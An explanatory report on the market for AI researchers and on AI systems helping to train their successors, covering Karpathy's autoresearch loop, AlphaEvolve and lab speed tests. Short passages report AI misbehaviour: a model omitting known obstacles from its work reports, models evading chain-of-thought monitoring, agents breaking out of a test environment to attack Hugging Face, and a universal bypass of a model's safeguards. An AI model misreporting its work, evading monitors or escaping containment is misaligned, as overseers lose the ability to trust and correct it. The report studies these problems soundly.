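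The Zeki ratio also depends heavily on growth. If a lab with 1,000 researchers loses 100 in a year and grows by 27 percent, DeepMind's annual rate in Zeki's data, it has to hire 370 people, or 3.7 for each departure. If it grows by 152 percent, Anthropic's rate, it has to hire 1,620, or about 16 for each departure. The faster growth makes the lab look about four times as good at keeping people, even though it lost the same share of its staff. Growth could therefore account for much of Anthropic's lead, but probably not all of it.

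Direct movement between the labs also favours Anthropic. SignalFire found that engineers were nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as to go the other way, though it pointed out that DeepMind had a larger pool of long-serving staff ready to move. Google is the most common source of recruits for both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

Neither dataset is ideal for studying prominent researchers, because SignalFire's retention figures cover employees in general and Zeki excludes managers and executives, which probably removes some of the best-known names. SignalFire (2026) gives no new retention rates for individual labs, but it reports that 9.2 percent of staff at six frontier labs work in human resources and recruiting, a higher share than at large technology companies.

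### Non-compete clauses in California and Britain

A researcher in San Francisco can usually leave one lab and join its main competitor within days. Non-compete clauses bar employees from doing this for a period after they leave, but California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids even narrow ones in employment contracts. *CA SB699* extends the rule to contracts signed elsewhere. A researcher who moves from London can rely on it in California, although it doesn't bind an English court.

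Californian labs therefore have to pay people to stay, typically with shares that vest over several years, so that employees who leave early lose the unvested ones. A rival can offset this loss by compensating recruits for the shares they forfeit, as Meta did in its 2025 offers, but this makes each hire more expensive. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* points out that athletes often have long contracts, whereas a competitor can approach an AI researcher at any time.

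British law starts from a similar principle, but courts will enforce a non-compete clause if the employer shows that it is reasonable. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have one, typically lasting around six months. Courts rarely enforce clauses longer than a year. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) notes that a temporary ban may be justified when sensitive knowledge is difficult to separate from an employee's experience, as it is for many AI researchers.

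British employers also use garden leave, in which a departing employee stays on the payroll but doesn't work. People under a non-compete clause usually receive nothing, according to The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026). Google DeepMind put some senior researchers on paid leave for a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. A former employee asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" DeepMind is presumably willing to pay for the leave because much of what a researcher knows about the lab's methods may be out of date after a year.

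These restrictions may soon change. In October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation that he called the "Bosman ruling for the innovation sector", according to Mishcon de Reya's *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026). The 1995 Bosman ruling let footballers change clubs at the end of a contract without a transfer fee.

The November Budget confirmed that the reform would cover the whole economy. According to A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government hasn't yet chosen between a ban, a time limit and a salary threshold. The firm expects a planned consultation on other restrictions to include garden leave. If the law didn't restrict garden leave, DeepMind could keep paying departing staff not to work.

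The Competition and Markets Authority's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* favours banning the clauses for lower earners and limiting their duration for higher earners, who would include almost everyone at a frontier lab. It cites evidence that California's ban on non-competes helped Silicon Valley succeed, because people took knowledge with them when they changed companies.

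The wider evidence is less clear. The Department for Business and Trade cites one American estimate that a national ban on non-compete clauses would raise patents by 20 to 34 percent a year, and another that spending on research and development might fall by up to 8.1 percent. A region can gain when researchers change employers, even if the lab that trained them loses.

### Meta's expensive new team

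Meta's hiring campaign is the closest thing to a test of whether a company can reach the frontier of AI by paying for top researchers. It began after Meta released the Llama 4 family of models to poor reviews in April 2025. Yann LeCun later admitted that the benchmark results "were fudged a little bit", because Meta had reported scores from specially tuned versions. In Futurism's *Missing Spark*, he recalls that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

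By August 2025 Meta had recruited more than 50 researchers, and in October it laid off 600 people from its older AI units. The new team finished pretraining its first model by the end of December. According to *New York Times* reporting that Williams cites, Meta then missed a planned March release because the model did worse than Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Meta released the model as Muse Spark on 8 April 2026.

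Meta built a team and a model, Muse Spark, in under a year. That was an achievement, but Kan and colleagues found that Muse Spark trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese models that anyone could download, on most benchmarks. Meta's position relative to other labs had arguably worsened, since its Llama 3 models had been the best of their kind when they came out.

Williams suspected that Muse Spark was less useful in practice than its strong benchmark scores suggested. He thought Meta lacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's skill in post-training, and wasn't sure Zuckerberg could buy that skill at any price.

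Meta made some progress with an update, Muse Spark 1.1. In July Kan and colleagues judged it to be about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 for general work as an agent, although Anthropic had released stronger models by then. They didn't plan to move any of their own work to it, but they argued that Meta's rate of improvement mattered more than its current position, and that Meta had the best chance of any large technology company of catching Anthropic and OpenAI.

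They also named developments that would make them much less optimistic, including the loss of Meta's top researchers. Jiahui Yu announced in August that he was leaving. In September, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, one of the best-paid people in the industry, was leaving too. Tulloch had stayed until Meta launched a new family of Muse models, and his reasons for leaving were unclear. Meta was still attracting people, including Luke Metz, so these losses don't amount to a collapse.

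By the autumn, Meta's spending had made it a serious competitor again, but not one of the leaders. If its models catch up, the recruits won't deserve all the credit. Meta also assigned about 3,000 engineers to create tasks for reinforcement learning in May 2026, and it is building five data centre clusters of more than a gigawatt each.

### What Google gained from Shazeer's return

Google paid about $2.7 billion in the deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who stayed for less than two years. To recover that in 22 months through efficiency alone, the illustrative lab with $10 billion of compute a year would need a gain of about 15 percent from the first day. Google would need a smaller percentage gain because it spends much more, and the $2.7 billion paid for more than Shazeer.

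The results are just as hard to interpret. Google's models improved while Shazeer was co-leading Gemini, and Gemini 3 Pro briefly brought the company attention in late 2025. By July 2026, before Google's autumn models came out, Kan and colleagues thought Google had "faded dramatically", particularly in coding. Shazeer probably had a limited influence on both the rise and the decline. If he deserves credit for the rise, he presumably also shares the blame for the decline, most of which seems to have happened before he left in June.

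To know what he added, we would need to see the Gemini models that Google would have built without him. Comparing the models from before and after his return doesn't isolate his contribution, because Google was also adding chips, data and hundreds of other staff.

Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead because companies tend to make their most expensive hires after a bad result, as Meta did after Llama 4, and a very bad result is often followed by a better one whoever is in charge. Delays between research and release further distort the comparison, since a researcher's best idea may reach users only after they have joined a competitor, and that competitor's next model may include little of their work.

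### What happens when a star dies

Economists partly get around these problems by studying scientists who died early. Scientists usually change jobs for reasons connected with their work, but an early death is mostly unrelated to how well the scientist's colleagues are doing, so economists can use it to estimate what those colleagues lose.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared the dead scientists' co-authors with similar researchers whose star collaborators were still alive. After the death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and didn't recover. The effect depended more on whether the co-author and the star worked on similar ideas than on whether they worked in the same place, which suggests that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

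A loss of 5 to 8 percent is far smaller than the pay gaps at AI labs. The pay could still be rational, since a few percent of a very large budget is a lot of money. But a loss this small is evidence against the belief that a team is helpless without its most famous member.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a star scientist died, researchers who had never worked with the star published about 8 percent more in the star's field, and their extra papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Some outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. A star at an AI lab who has firm views and controls compute could plausibly discourage alternatives in the same way.

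Studies of what happens when a department hires a star are closer to the labs' situation than studies of what happens when a star dies. *How Stars Matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) examined university departments of evolutionary biology that recruited a star. Existing staff didn't become more productive overall, because those who worked on related subjects did better and the others did worse. The main benefit was that the department attracted better recruits afterwards, which supports one of the labs' reasons for paying so much.

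All three studies concern academic biologists and measure published papers, while frontier labs publish little. The studies therefore don show whether a star's effect is larger or smaller at a frontier lab. It could be larger because a few people there can direct a budget that no biology department has, or smaller because hundreds of people contribute to each model and can continue a departing colleague's work from shared code and records.

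### The case for teams and organisation

Sanders and Schneier argue that scientific institutions should build collaborative, mission-driven structures instead of offering enormous pay to compete for top talent. They are mainly concerned with whether society benefits from AI, so a lab could accept their argument and still find it profitable to hire a star researcher.

Investment banking offers more direct evidence on whether hiring stars is profitable. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed more than 1,000 highly ranked stock analysts at American investment banks. Nearly half of those who changed firms did poorly in the following year, and performance fell by about 20 percent on average. Much of the success that had been credited to the analysts' talent came from the colleagues and systems they left behind. Groysberg later found that people who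 moved with their teammates did better, which may be one reason labs like to hire groups.

AI researchers depend on their colleagues and their lab's resources at least as much as stock analysts do. Jumper's paper on AlphaFold 2 has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have since left DeepMind, according to Zeki. A researcher who changes labs also has to learn a new codebase and new internal tools. Kan and colleagues take talent very seriously, but they list it as only one of three things that a frontier model needs, along with data and compute.

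Anthropic's record partly supports this view. It refused to match Meta's largest offers, kept most of its staff and had better models than Meta throughout the period. But it was also recruiting Karpathy, Jumper and other well-known people, so it is a poor example of a lab that succeeded without stars.

A lab can be right to pay a great deal for a prominent researcher who gives it a slight advantage over its rivals, even if organisation explains most of the difference between a good lab and a poor one. The field as a whole benefits much less, because when a researcher moves from Google to OpenAI, Google loses much of what OpenAI gains.

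## How can a model help train its successor?

On 19 May 2026, Andrej Karpathy announced that he had joined Anthropic's pretraining team. Nick Joseph, who leads the team, wrote in a post quoted by TechRadar that Karpathy would build a group "focused on using Claude to accelerate pretraining research itself".

Karpathy wrote his PhD on neural networks at Stanford and interned at DeepMind. After leaving Tesla in 2022, he returned to OpenAI for a shorter stint, then founded Eureka Labs, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI's Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic To Boost Claude Research* (2026). He is also a popular teacher on YouTube, and he coined the term "vibe coding" for letting an AI model do most of the programming. Axios reports that he plans to return to education eventually.

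An experiment he ran two months before he took his new job is the best guide to what it involves. Fortune (2026) suggested that he would largely be teaching others the method he had used. Anthropic's later figures cover the whole company and don't isolate what his group has achieved. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's research and development, up from zero in February. The chart of pretraining progress that Anthropic's chief science officer published in December also combines the work of many teams.

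### The autoresearch loop

nanochat is a small codebase that Karpathy published in 2025 so that anyone could train a simple language model. He improved it by hand. He would change something in the code, train a 12-layer model for about five minutes and check whether the change had helped. In March 2026 he handed this routine to a coding agent and named the project "autoresearch".

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, explains that three files matter. `prepare.py` prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent must leave it alone. `train.py` contains the network and the training program, and the agent may change anything in it. `program.md` holds instructions in ordinary English, which a person writes and improves. The agent then works through a loop:

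1. Read the instructions and the earlier results, and choose a change.
2. Edit `train.py`.
3. Train a new model from scratch for five minutes.
4. Measure how well the model predicts text that it has not seen.
5. If the score beats the best so far, keep the edited file as the new starting point. Otherwise, restore the old file.
6. Go back to step 1.

Karpathy explained in a post quoted by Garry's List that the agent saves each improvement as a separate version of the code. So a person can check in the morning what changed overnight and in what order.

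Each experiment takes five minutes, so the agent runs about 12 an hour, or 100 in a night. On one chip rented at $3 an hour, a night's experiments cost about $25, plus the cost of running the agent. The fixed time limit also makes it possible to compare very different changes. A larger network may learn more from each page of text but process fewer pages in five minutes, and the score shows whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

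The score is the number of bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token that actually came next, and B is the length of the text in bytes (in English, a byte is roughly one character). A token to which the model gave a 50 percent chance adds 1 bit, one with a 25 percent chance adds 2 bits, and one that the model was certain of adds nothing. Lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows a fair comparison between models that cut text into different pieces.

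Frontier labs use closely related scores. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says that the company has measured pretraining progress over the years primarily by how well its models predict unseen text. On its current test, where lower is again better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the latest models below 0.8. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that researchers can use such a score to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, although it doesn't capture anything that reinforcement learning adds later. Pretraining suits this kind of automation unusually well because researchers already agree on one number to reduce.

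### One cycle, with invented numbers

Suppose that the original code scores 1.0000 bits per byte. The agent guesses that the weights change too slowly for such a short run, so it raises the learning rate, which controls how far they move at each update, by 20 percent. It trains a new model, which scores 0.9960. That is lower than 1.0000, so the agent keeps the change and starts the next experiment from the new code. The first five experiments might go like this:

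| Experiment | Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the learning rate by 20 percent | 0.9960 | Keep |
| 2 | Add two layers | 0.9990 | Discard |
| 3 | Halve the batch size | 0.9910 | Keep |
| 4 | Rewrite part of the network | Program crashes | Discard |
| 5 | Start from smaller random weights | 0.9905 | Keep |

The model with two extra layers beat the original code, but the agent discarded it because it did worse than the current best of 0.9960. Halving the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each update of its weights, helped by allowing more updates in five minutes.

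The gain of 0.0005 in experiment 5 could easily be luck if the same code gives scores that differ by about 0.001 from one run to the next. The agent keeps the change anyway, so every later idea has to beat a score that may have been a fluke.

### What 700 experiments produced

*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy let an agent run for two days, during which it carried out about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved the small model. About 3 percent of the experiments succeeded, which would be a poor result for a person who spent a day on each.

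Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a model with 24 layers. In nanochat's *Leaderboard* he records how long eight chips take to train a model that matches GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 over 168 hours at a cost of about $43,000. The time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours:

(2.02 − 1.80) / 2.02 = 10.9 percent.

This agrees with the widely reported 11 percent. Most of the saving came from training on less text, about 8.7 tokens per weight instead of 9.5. But the "larger model" was still tiny by frontier lab standards, since one training run cost less than $50.

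The figure of 700 doesn't quite fit the public version of autoresearch. At five minutes each, 700 runs on one chip would take 58 hours, not counting startup time. Karpathy notes that he used a private version, which may have had more chips or shorter runs.

Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, also tried the method on a model trained with company data. He reported a 19 percent improvement after 37 experiments in one night. A less carefully tuned model leaves more easy improvements to find, so this result doesn't mean that his agent was better than Karpathy's.

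Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that also improve models through automatic trial and error. One such method, neural architecture search, tries many network designs and keeps the best. Karpathy called it "totally useless by comparison" because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet.

Many of the early gains came from adjusting numbers such as the batch size, which older methods can also do, perhaps with fewer runs. But Karpathy later described a second round in which he told the agent to look for ideas in a related project. It wrote new parts for the network, some of which helped, and the training time fell again, to 1.65 hours. An older search program could not have read the other project's code and adapted it.

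That project was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set by people and agents between May 2024 and March 2026, as the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents discovered that a setting in the program had had no effect for months.

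METR rated none of the four records as a deep idea or a breakthrough. But recent human records were much the same, and shallow or moderate changes accounted for most of the total speed-up. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Nobody knows how many failed attempts came before them or how much help the agents had.

### Luck, overfitting and scale

Karpathy trained the same 24-layer model seven times with identical code and scored each one on CORE, a set of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three of the seven models fell below GPT-2's score of 0.2565. A researcher who ran the code once before a useless change and once after it could easily have mistaken this random variation for an improvement.

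Bits per byte varies less than CORE, but with enough attempts even a little variation causes trouble. Suppose that all 700 changes did nothing, that the agent tested each one once, and that scores differed only by luck. The second run, counting the original code as the first, would have a one in two chance of being the best so far, the third a one in three chance, and so on. The expected number of useless changes that the agent would keep is

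1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.

Luck could therefore explain the apparent gains from several of Karpathy's 20 changes, but it is unlikely to explain their combined effect. He trained the improved 24-layer model five times, and its CORE score averaged 0.2690, compared with an average of 0.2571 for the seven earlier runs. The difference is more than twice the typical variation between single runs.

Researchers usually guard against lucky results by repeating promising experiments and ignoring very small gains. OpenAI requires both in a public contest to train a small model in ten minutes. A new record has to beat the old one by a minimum margin, and the entrant has to submit enough runs to show that such a result would occur by luck less than 1 percent of the time.

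Another protection is to remove the changes one at a time after the search and see whether the result gets worse. The AI company Prime Intellect did this after its agents took part in a speedrun. Some changes an agent had kept turned out to be harmful, and removing them improved its record by about 20 training steps. These checks took only about 5 percent of all the runs.

Repeating an experiment doesn't protect against overfitting to the score. An agent that compares hundreds of versions on the same text may end up with settings that suit only that text. It may also choose a method that learns quickly for five minutes and then stalls. If it could edit the scoring program, it could lower the score without improving the model, so Karpathy's instructions forbid it to edit `prepare.py`.

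Researchers can detect overfitting with a test that played no part in the search. CORE was such a test for Karpathy, because the agent had searched for changes that reduced bits per byte. Both measures improved on the larger model, so the 20 changes together had probably made training better in general.

A real gain on a small model can still disappear when the model grows. The blogger adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, describes a 10.5-hour session that improved the small model's score by 2.82 percent. The biggest gain came from halving the batch size. But Karpathy had found, a month before he published autoresearch, that a batch of about 500,000 tokens he had tuned on a 12-layer model was too small for a 26-layer model, which did better with a million. He replaced the fixed number with a formula that calculates the batch size from the number of layers.

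An agent can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a good idea, which is harder to notice. According to research that METR cites, the biggest gains in efficiency have come from inventions that help more as models grow, such as the transformer. A five-minute test on a small model may show no benefit from such an idea, and the agent will discard it. Some discoveries made on small models do still work on larger ones. Muon, a method of updating the weights that a contestant invented for the NanoGPT speedrun, was later used to train Kimi K2, a far larger model.

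Karpathy expects the frontier labs to deal with scale by using many agents at once. The agents would tune small models together and move the best ideas to larger and larger ones, with people contributing "on the edges" if at all. He admitted this would be much more complex than his experiment, which involved only 630 lines of code, but he called the remaining work "just engineering".

The engineering would still use a lot of compute. Suppose a lab tests 1,000 ideas using 1 unit of compute each, then repeats the best 50 using 100 units each and the best 5 using 10,000 units each. The rounds use 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 units, so the last five experiments use 89 percent of the compute. Agents can propose an almost unlimited number of ideas for the first round, but the lab has to be selective about which ones it tests with more compute.

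### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Karpathy's agent improved a model much smaller than the one it ran on. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, had already come closer to a model that helps train its own successor. In this system, Gemini models rewrite programs to improve the programs' scores. METR mentions AlphaEvolve and autoresearch as anecdotal evidence that AI can contribute to AI research on its own.

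To use AlphaEvolve, engineers supply a working program, mark the parts that may change and write an automatic test. Gemini proposes edits, and the system runs and scores each new version. Autoresearch continues only from the best version so far, whereas AlphaEvolve stores many good ones and includes some of them in each prompt to Gemini.

AlphaEvolve can keep a slightly worse program and build on it later, which helps when two changes work only in combination. In the invented example, the two extra layers might have helped if the agent had also lowered the learning rate. Autoresearch discards the layers after one bad score, and the agent may never return to them.

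Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that controls how a chip carries out one operation. This kernel multiplied large tables of numbers during Gemini's training, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the work into pieces. This made the kernel 23 percent faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent.

The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5 percent of the training time. A program that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 percent less time, and 19 percent of 5 percent is roughly 1 percent.

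AlphaEvolve also wrote a new rule for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, and the rule reduces this waste by matching jobs to machines better. Engineers could test each version in a simulation of past workloads before using it on real ones. Google DeepMind said that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

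For a lab that spends $10 billion a year on compute, 0.7 percent is worth $70 million. Google's gains are also more convincing than most results from small models, because the company measured them in the systems it actually runs.

### Anthropic's speed test

Every time Anthropic releases a Claude model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old code, so Claude can't save time by leaving out part of the job. Autoresearch differs in that the training time is fixed and the goal is a better model.

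In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, according to Anthropic. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, but doesn't say how much faster the same person could make it in a week.

Such multiples can exaggerate the time saved. If the original code took an hour, a speed-up of 3 would reduce this to 20 minutes, a speed-up of 4 to 15 minutes and a speed-up of 52 to about 70 seconds. The speed-up of 3 saves 40 minutes, and going from 3 to 52 saves less than 19 more.

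Anthropic itself warns against treating the result as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how much the original code can be improved. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code that trains frontier models. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent gain is probably a better guide to what one such improvement is worth in practice, although a lab can combine many of them.

The test is more useful for comparing models. Claude's result on the same task rose from 3 to 52 in 11 months, so Claude became much better at this kind of work. Anthropic describes Claude as superhuman at optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment. The test doesn't measure how often agents succeed at the less clearly defined tasks of an ordinary working day.

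### Why research directions lack a quick score

Autoresearch, AlphaEvolve and the speed test all depend on a score that a computer can calculate quickly and without human judgement. A model can then be wrong most of the time and still be useful, since testing a bad idea takes only a few minutes of computing. Karpathy wrote that agents could do research on any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a substitute requiring less computing, such as the result from a smaller model.

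People can sometimes create a score for a more open-ended problem. In Anthropic's project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, the researchers took the weak supervisor's own performance as the floor and that of the strong model, trained on correct answers, as the ceiling. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed:

share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

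If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 75 would close 75 percent of the gap. Two researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents later closed 97 percent, working for a total of 800 hours and using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

Choosing a research direction means making these decisions, and the result may take months. An agent in Karpathy's loop gets 12 results an hour, whereas a team that spends six months on each direction gets two a year. Even then, a direction may fail because of a bug or a shortage of chips, or because a good idea came too early. The team also rarely finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently, because few labs have the resources to pursue the rejected direction as well.

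Anthropic has tried to measure a small part of this judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It then showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the person's was better. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the person's 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time.

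Anthropic had picked moments when the person's choice was poor. In 127 other cases, where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The scoring also relied on hindsight, and since no one had carried out the models' suggestions, the judge had to guess where they would have led.

A simpler example comes from nanochat, whose largest gain in early 2026 came from a change of training data just before the autoresearch result. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before a contributor known as ddudek found that one from the chip company Nvidia worked much better. Switching to it cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27 percent, more than twice the saving from the agent's 20 changes.

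An agent following the rules of the public autoresearch could not have found this improvement, because the dataset is chosen in the file it must not edit. Even if it had been allowed to edit that file, it could not have used bits per byte to judge the change, because the new dataset came with new test text and the scores before and after were not comparable. Karpathy had to use CORE to decide whether the new data was better.

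## Why do labs want their researchers to work with their own models?

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes nothing else will keep the company at the frontier. He compares this with the company's decision around 2017 to seek far more compute than it had planned. But he adds that he isn't saying that a great acceleration of AI research is right for the field as a whole. A lab can hold both views if it expects its rivals to go ahead anyway.

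### The head start before release

The competitive argument depends on research gains compounding. If better models speed up research, a lab that has them should pull further ahead of its rivals with each new model.

The advantage starts before release, because a lab's researchers can use its models before the public can. Anthropic's researchers were working with Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) still described Mythos as unreleased in April. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI also used GPT-6.2 Astra internally before releasing it.

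Suppose a lab keeps a new model to itself for two months and does research 20 percent faster with it than with the best model on sale. It completes 2.4 months' work in that time, gaining about 12 days on a rival that has to use the public model. Three such models a year would give it a lead of just over a month. It would have no such advantage over a rival with an equally good unreleased model.

Labs can also run their models more cheaply than outsiders can. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Few university groups could afford that for each researcher. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run the model. But its president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company didn't have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that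 solves hard problems. If a researcher's agent uses computing power that would otherwise serve a paying customer, its real cost to OpenAI may be close to the list price.

Researchers seem to value coding agents highly. OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), 101 people took part. Nobody had to give up any compute or staff, so the answers are probably better evidence of strong enthusiasm than of the agents' exact value.

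Rivals have nevertheless stayed close. In April the Chinese company DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer. In a March podcast interview, transcribed in Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, Karpathy estimated that models anyone can download were six to eight months behind, down from an earlier 18 months. If private models had given the leaders a strongly compounding advantage, the gap should have grown. But coding agents had only recently become good enough to matter, so these estimates may have come too early to show an effect.

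Labs that are behind can also copy the leaders. They can learn from published methods such as autoresearch, and researchers who change employers bring unpublished methods with them. They can even train their models on the output of a stronger one (distillation). OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it presumably regards copying as a real threat to its lead.

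### What builders learn from daily use

Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI could develop its models further only by seeing how people used them in real work. A lab's own researchers are a convenient source of this feedback. A customer can report a fault, but a researcher may also know which part of the training caused it and be able to change it.

For example, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. A researcher who relies on such a report may base her next experiment on a result that doesn't exist. That gives her a strong reason to fix the problem, perhaps by adding training tasks in which a file is missing and rewarding the model for mentioning it.

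This feedback comes from unusual users, however. AI researchers mostly want help with code and experiments, and a lab that listens mainly to them will improve its models for AI research first. OpenAI has made a similar choice deliberately. Pachocki believes it could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but it gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research, which he considers more urgent. (Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards.)

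Outsiders can find models' weaknesses too. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology in August 2026, describes a test by a team based mainly at Princeton. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave agents those questions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and compute. Those researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

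The team then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course, and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Still, people who had no part in building the models were able to diagnose these faults in detail, so insiders have a clearer advantage in fixing faults than in finding them.

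### Safety research from the inside

Labs also argue that safety research needs the strongest models. Pachocki says progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to general progress in AI. His main example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the thoughts a reasoning model writes out before it answers and looks for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if training doesn't reward or punish the thoughts themselves, since the model could then learn to hide the bad ones.

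To avoid that pressure, OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, o1-preview, so outsiders with only the finished product can't study it. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out. Researchers need access to a model's reasoning to discover this.

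A lab could also use agents to do safety research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can do alignment research too. The best example so far is Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, although the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. But if a model is slightly misaligned, its alignment research may be flawed in ways that are hard to see, and Anthropic warns that rare faults could become more frequent as models build their successors. People would have to check the work, but Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

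Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that the world will need them to defend against other AI. Kahn (2026) calls this circular in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, because the proposed defence against powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument makes sense if someone else would build the dangerous systems anyway, but it is much weaker when the danger comes from the lab itself. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

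The main objection to studying AI from inside a lab is that the same company builds the model, uses it to develop the next one and judges whether both are safe, while earning money from continued development. The measurements can also be circular, as when Anthropic used a copy of Claude to assess whether Claude had succeeded in its coding sessions.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every kind of forbidden request. This took six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Transformer concluded that the public had to rely on OpenAI "grading its own homework".

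Insiders sometimes publish things inconvenient for their employer. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. These statements are useful evidence, but OpenAI still decided for itself whether to release the model.

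Researchers can sometimes study a lab's best models without working for it. METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic from the inside, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This kind of arrangement gives outsiders much of an employee's access without the salary and shares, but they still need the company's permission.

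### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October 2025 that it was plausible the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*.

In March 2026, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that people should be able to give OpenAI's AI research intern tasks of a few days, according to Hvylya's *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern*. The September announcement limited this to "well-defined" tasks under human direction, an easier goal than independent work.

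Its own figures show that over the previous six months, when the intern succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once more than half the time. A human intern needs correcting too, so this doesn't contradict the claim. But OpenAI gave no success rate in its announcement that the system had to reach, so outsiders can't check whether it passed.

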